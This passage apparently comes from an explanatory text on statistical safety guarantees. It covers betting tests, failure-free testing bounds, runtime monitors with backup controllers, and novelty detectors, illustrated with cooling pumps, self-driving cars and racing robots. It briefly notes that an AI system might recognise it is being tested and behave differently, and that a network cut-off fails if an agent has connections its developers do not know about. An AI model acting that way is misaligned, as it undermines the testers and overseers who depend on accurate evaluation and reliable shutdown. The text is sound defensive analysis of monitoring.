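For the two cooling pumps, the set with independent failure rates between 0.01 and 0.03 allows an average of at most 0.9 double failures in 1,000 shifts. Under this set, the probability of five or more double failures is at most about 0.002. With the contaminated oil, the true average is 5.1, so a test that rejects the set at five or more would reject it about 58% of the time. Wider sets are harder to refute. The set that leaves the relation between the pumps open allows an average of up to 30 double failures, and no data made up of the listed outcomes can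 refute the set of all distributions over them.

A tester who wants to check continuously can use an imaginary bet. Recall the law in which every even-numbered entry of a sequence is 0 with probability 0.9, while the odd entries may be anything. A bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each even entry. A 1 multiplies the bettor's wealth by 6, and a 0 multiplies it by 4/9. If the law is true, the average multiplier is

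$$0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{4}{9} = 1,$$

so the bet is fair. By a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000. If the probability of a 0 drops to 0.4, a bettor who starts at that moment typically reaches 1,000 after about ten even entries. Demanding a million units instead would cut the risk of a false alarm a thousandfold but roughly double the delay. The odd entries never help, because a law that permits anything there makes no prediction to test.

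Disagreement between models is another warning sign. Developers train several models on the same data and treat a prediction as unreliable where the models differ. This works best where data are scarce. But if every model omits the oil tank, they may all agree that the pumps fail independently. Running several models also takes time. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes a method that sent a wheeled robot to explore where its models disagreed. The method did much worse in reality than in simulation, mainly because the robot had to maintain and evaluate five models as it moved.

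### Structures that predict the same data

Sometimes no check on existing data can reveal a structural error. Suppose operators keep a valve's pressure between 1 and 5 bar. In model A, the probability of a jam is 1% per bar at any pressure. Model B gives the same probabilities up to 5 bar, but above that the seal deforms and the probability climbs to 40% at 6 bar. Any log of the operators' shifts is equally probable under both models, so even data from a million shifts can't help us determine which is right.

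If an AI controller raises the pressure to 6 bar, model A predicts a 6% risk of a jam per shift and model B predicts 40%. Each jam multiplies the odds in favour of B by 6.7, and each shift without one multiplies them by 0.64. Two jams in a row would multiply the odds by 44. The tester can quickly learn which model predicts better, but only by taking the risk that the guarantee should have ruled out. A cautious tester could raise the pressure in small steps, which works if the seal deforms gradually but not if it fails all at once.

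The same problem arises when two models differ only in the causes they assume, as in the earlier example of the vibrating pipe. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a car. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer cannot tell from that correlation how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse or a sensor degrades.

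### How much evidence failure-free tests give

Testing the real system doesn't require a model. If the system shares a hidden oil tank with another machine, the test includes the tank. The drawback is that this approach requires many tests.

Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this falls to 0.05:

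$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the risk is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the required number rises to about 4.7 million. For the self-driving car in the first section, a million miles without an intervention gives a 95% upper bound of three interventions per million miles. A car that needed one intervention per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one.

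Redundancy can reduce the testing needed if backup components fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two such components each fail at most once in $n$ uses, both fail together at most once in $n^2$ uses. About 3,000 failure-free tests of each component would then support a joint risk of one in a million. The two pumps did not fail independently, so this calculation does not apply to them. Testing the pair directly would again take about 3 million trials.

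The trials must also be independent, and shifts are not independent if the oil stays contaminated for whole years. After five clean years of 1,000 shifts each, treating the shifts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.0006 on the risk per shift, but if only the years are independent, the record shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 45% of years are contaminated.

Finally, the bound holds only while conditions stay the same, so a software update or a new group of users can make the old trials irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Three million runs in a simulator bound the probability of harm only in the simulated world.

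### Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Since no test covers every future condition, developers can keep checking the model while the system runs. The component that does this is a *runtime monitor*. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, it would work as follows:

1. Engineers write down the conditions the proof assumes, such as the weather, the state of the road and the behaviour of other vehicles.
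2. The main controller drives, while the monitor checks whether these assumptions still hold.
3. If they no longer hold, or soon may not, the monitor hands control to a backup system.
4. The backup system follows a smaller set of core safety rules, with a proof that relies on weaker assumptions, and brings the car to a safe state.

The backup is necessary because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A proof that covers a short period is also easier to find.

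Ammann's 2026 plan for the Safeguarded AI programme includes monitors that check observations against the mathematical model and alert people to anomalies that may affect safety. For some physical systems, she proposes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as one system. Certifying them together is the right approach because even a good backup won't help if the monitor activates it too late.

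The combined guarantee needs a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. Let $\delta$ be the proved limit on harm for the main controller in every world in its uncertainty set $U$. Let $\beta$ be the proved limit on harm once the backup takes over in the recoverable region, in every world in a larger set $W$. Finally, let $\mu$ be the probability that the world departs from $U$ and the system leaves the recoverable region before the backup takes over. If the true world is in $W$, then

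$$P(H) \le \delta + \mu + \beta.$$

The three terms cover harm before any departure, harm from switching too late, and harm after a timely switch. Proofs supply $\delta$ and $\beta$, but $\mu$ depends on how quickly a departure shows up in the observations.

Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and can see obstacles 40 metres ahead. It needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road and 25 on a wet one. If the model assumes a dry road but the road is wet, the car has about 1.1 seconds after an obstacle appears to detect the error and start braking. On ice it needs about 98 metres, so it can't stop in time even if it brakes immediately. The monitor has to detect ice before any obstacle appears and slow the car to about 32 km/h. But driving steadily along a straight road reveals little about grip, so the monitor may have to brake gently now and then to measure it.

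A more sensitive monitor reacts sooner but raises more false alarms. If it checks once a second and each check has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, the car will switch to its backup about every 17 minutes, often enough that passengers would soon want to turn the monitor off.

### When the monitor or backup fails

A monitor can't detect a departure that leaves all its measurements unchanged. The chemical plant's model tracks only temperature. If a toxic release doesn't change the distribution of temperatures, any alarm based on temperature is as likely to sound without the release as with it, and $\mu$ may be close to the whole probability of a release. The engineers could also monitor the river, ideally with something that responds to many poisons, such as live fish. This helps even if nobody has thought of the particular toxin, although someone must still recognize that the river needs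 monitoring.

In other cases, the first observable departure from the model is the harm itself. The test for the two pumps rejected the model only after five double failures, and one may be enough to destroy the plant. For the agent that screens genetic sequences, the first sign of a missing mechanism might be an outbreak. Monitoring helps in these cases only if there is an earlier warning. For example, the plant could shut down safely as soon as one pump fails. That protects against the oil as long as the second pump keeps working until the shutdown is complete. A screening agent could pass unusual sequences to human experts, but they might not know about the missing mechanism either.

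The backup may also share the wrong assumption. A third pump that draws oil from the same tank would fail 49% of the time after the first two had failed. Its proof relies on a set $W$ that excludes contaminated oil, so its value for $\beta$ in the formula does not apply. A backup that cools the plant with air would not have this problem, even if it were less reliable in ordinary shifts. The backup must not rely on the assumption that failed, even if it makes fewer assumptions than the main controller. A backup that stops an AI agent by cutting its network connection still assumes that the developers know every connection the agent has.

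Stopping is itself a policy, and it requires a safe state to stop in. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies learners that imitate an expert and can stop when the dynamics change in arbitrary ways. Stopping suits a robot that can put down a cup and wait, but not an aircraft in flight.

### Novelty detectors and learned safety predictors

Many monitors receive camera images, which contain too many pixel values to compare directly with a proof's assumptions. A *novelty detector* compresses each image $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, called a representation, and raises an alarm if few familiar images have similar representations.

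This works only if the representation separates the novel from the familiar. If it records only each road user's size and speed, for example, a person on an electric unicycle may look like a cyclist, although the two stop and turn differently. If $\phi$ gives both the same numbers, no alarm threshold can separate them. Any representation that compresses images must give some different images the same numbers, and nobody can check that the lost differences are harmless for things not yet invented. Vision models trained on very large and varied image collections keep more distinctions, so they are a sensible starting point, but they do not guarantee keeping every distinction that matters.

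Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, train world models to predict danger from images. Their system uses the most recent camera frames to estimate, for example, the probability that a small racing car will stay on the track for a given number of future frames. One version predicts safety directly, while another forecasts future observations and then passes them to a separate safety evaluator network. They tested both versions on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a physical model car.

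The version with a separate forecast did better over long periods, but small forecasting errors accumulated until the predicted images no longer resembled the evaluator's training images, which made its risk estimates unreliable. Mao and colleagues therefore adjusted the evaluator during operation, without human labels, to make its outputs on new images more confident. In their tests, this kept accuracy high under changed conditions and substantially reduced false positives. Without labels, however, the method can't detect when a new mechanism has made the evaluator's confident outputs wrong.

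They also *calibrate* the predictions, so that events with a forecast probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. The statistical guarantee behind this method requires the calibration data to resemble the data in use, which a structural change can prevent. Predictions that are well calibrated on average can also hide a structural error. For example, a predictor that gives the second cooling pump a 2% risk of failure in every shift is almost perfectly calibrated, since the true average is 1.98%, but the true risk is 26% after the first pump has failed.

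The evaluator also learns about only one kind of harm at a time. If its labels record only whether the car left the track, it can correctly predict that the car will stay on the track but give no warning that the battery will overheat.
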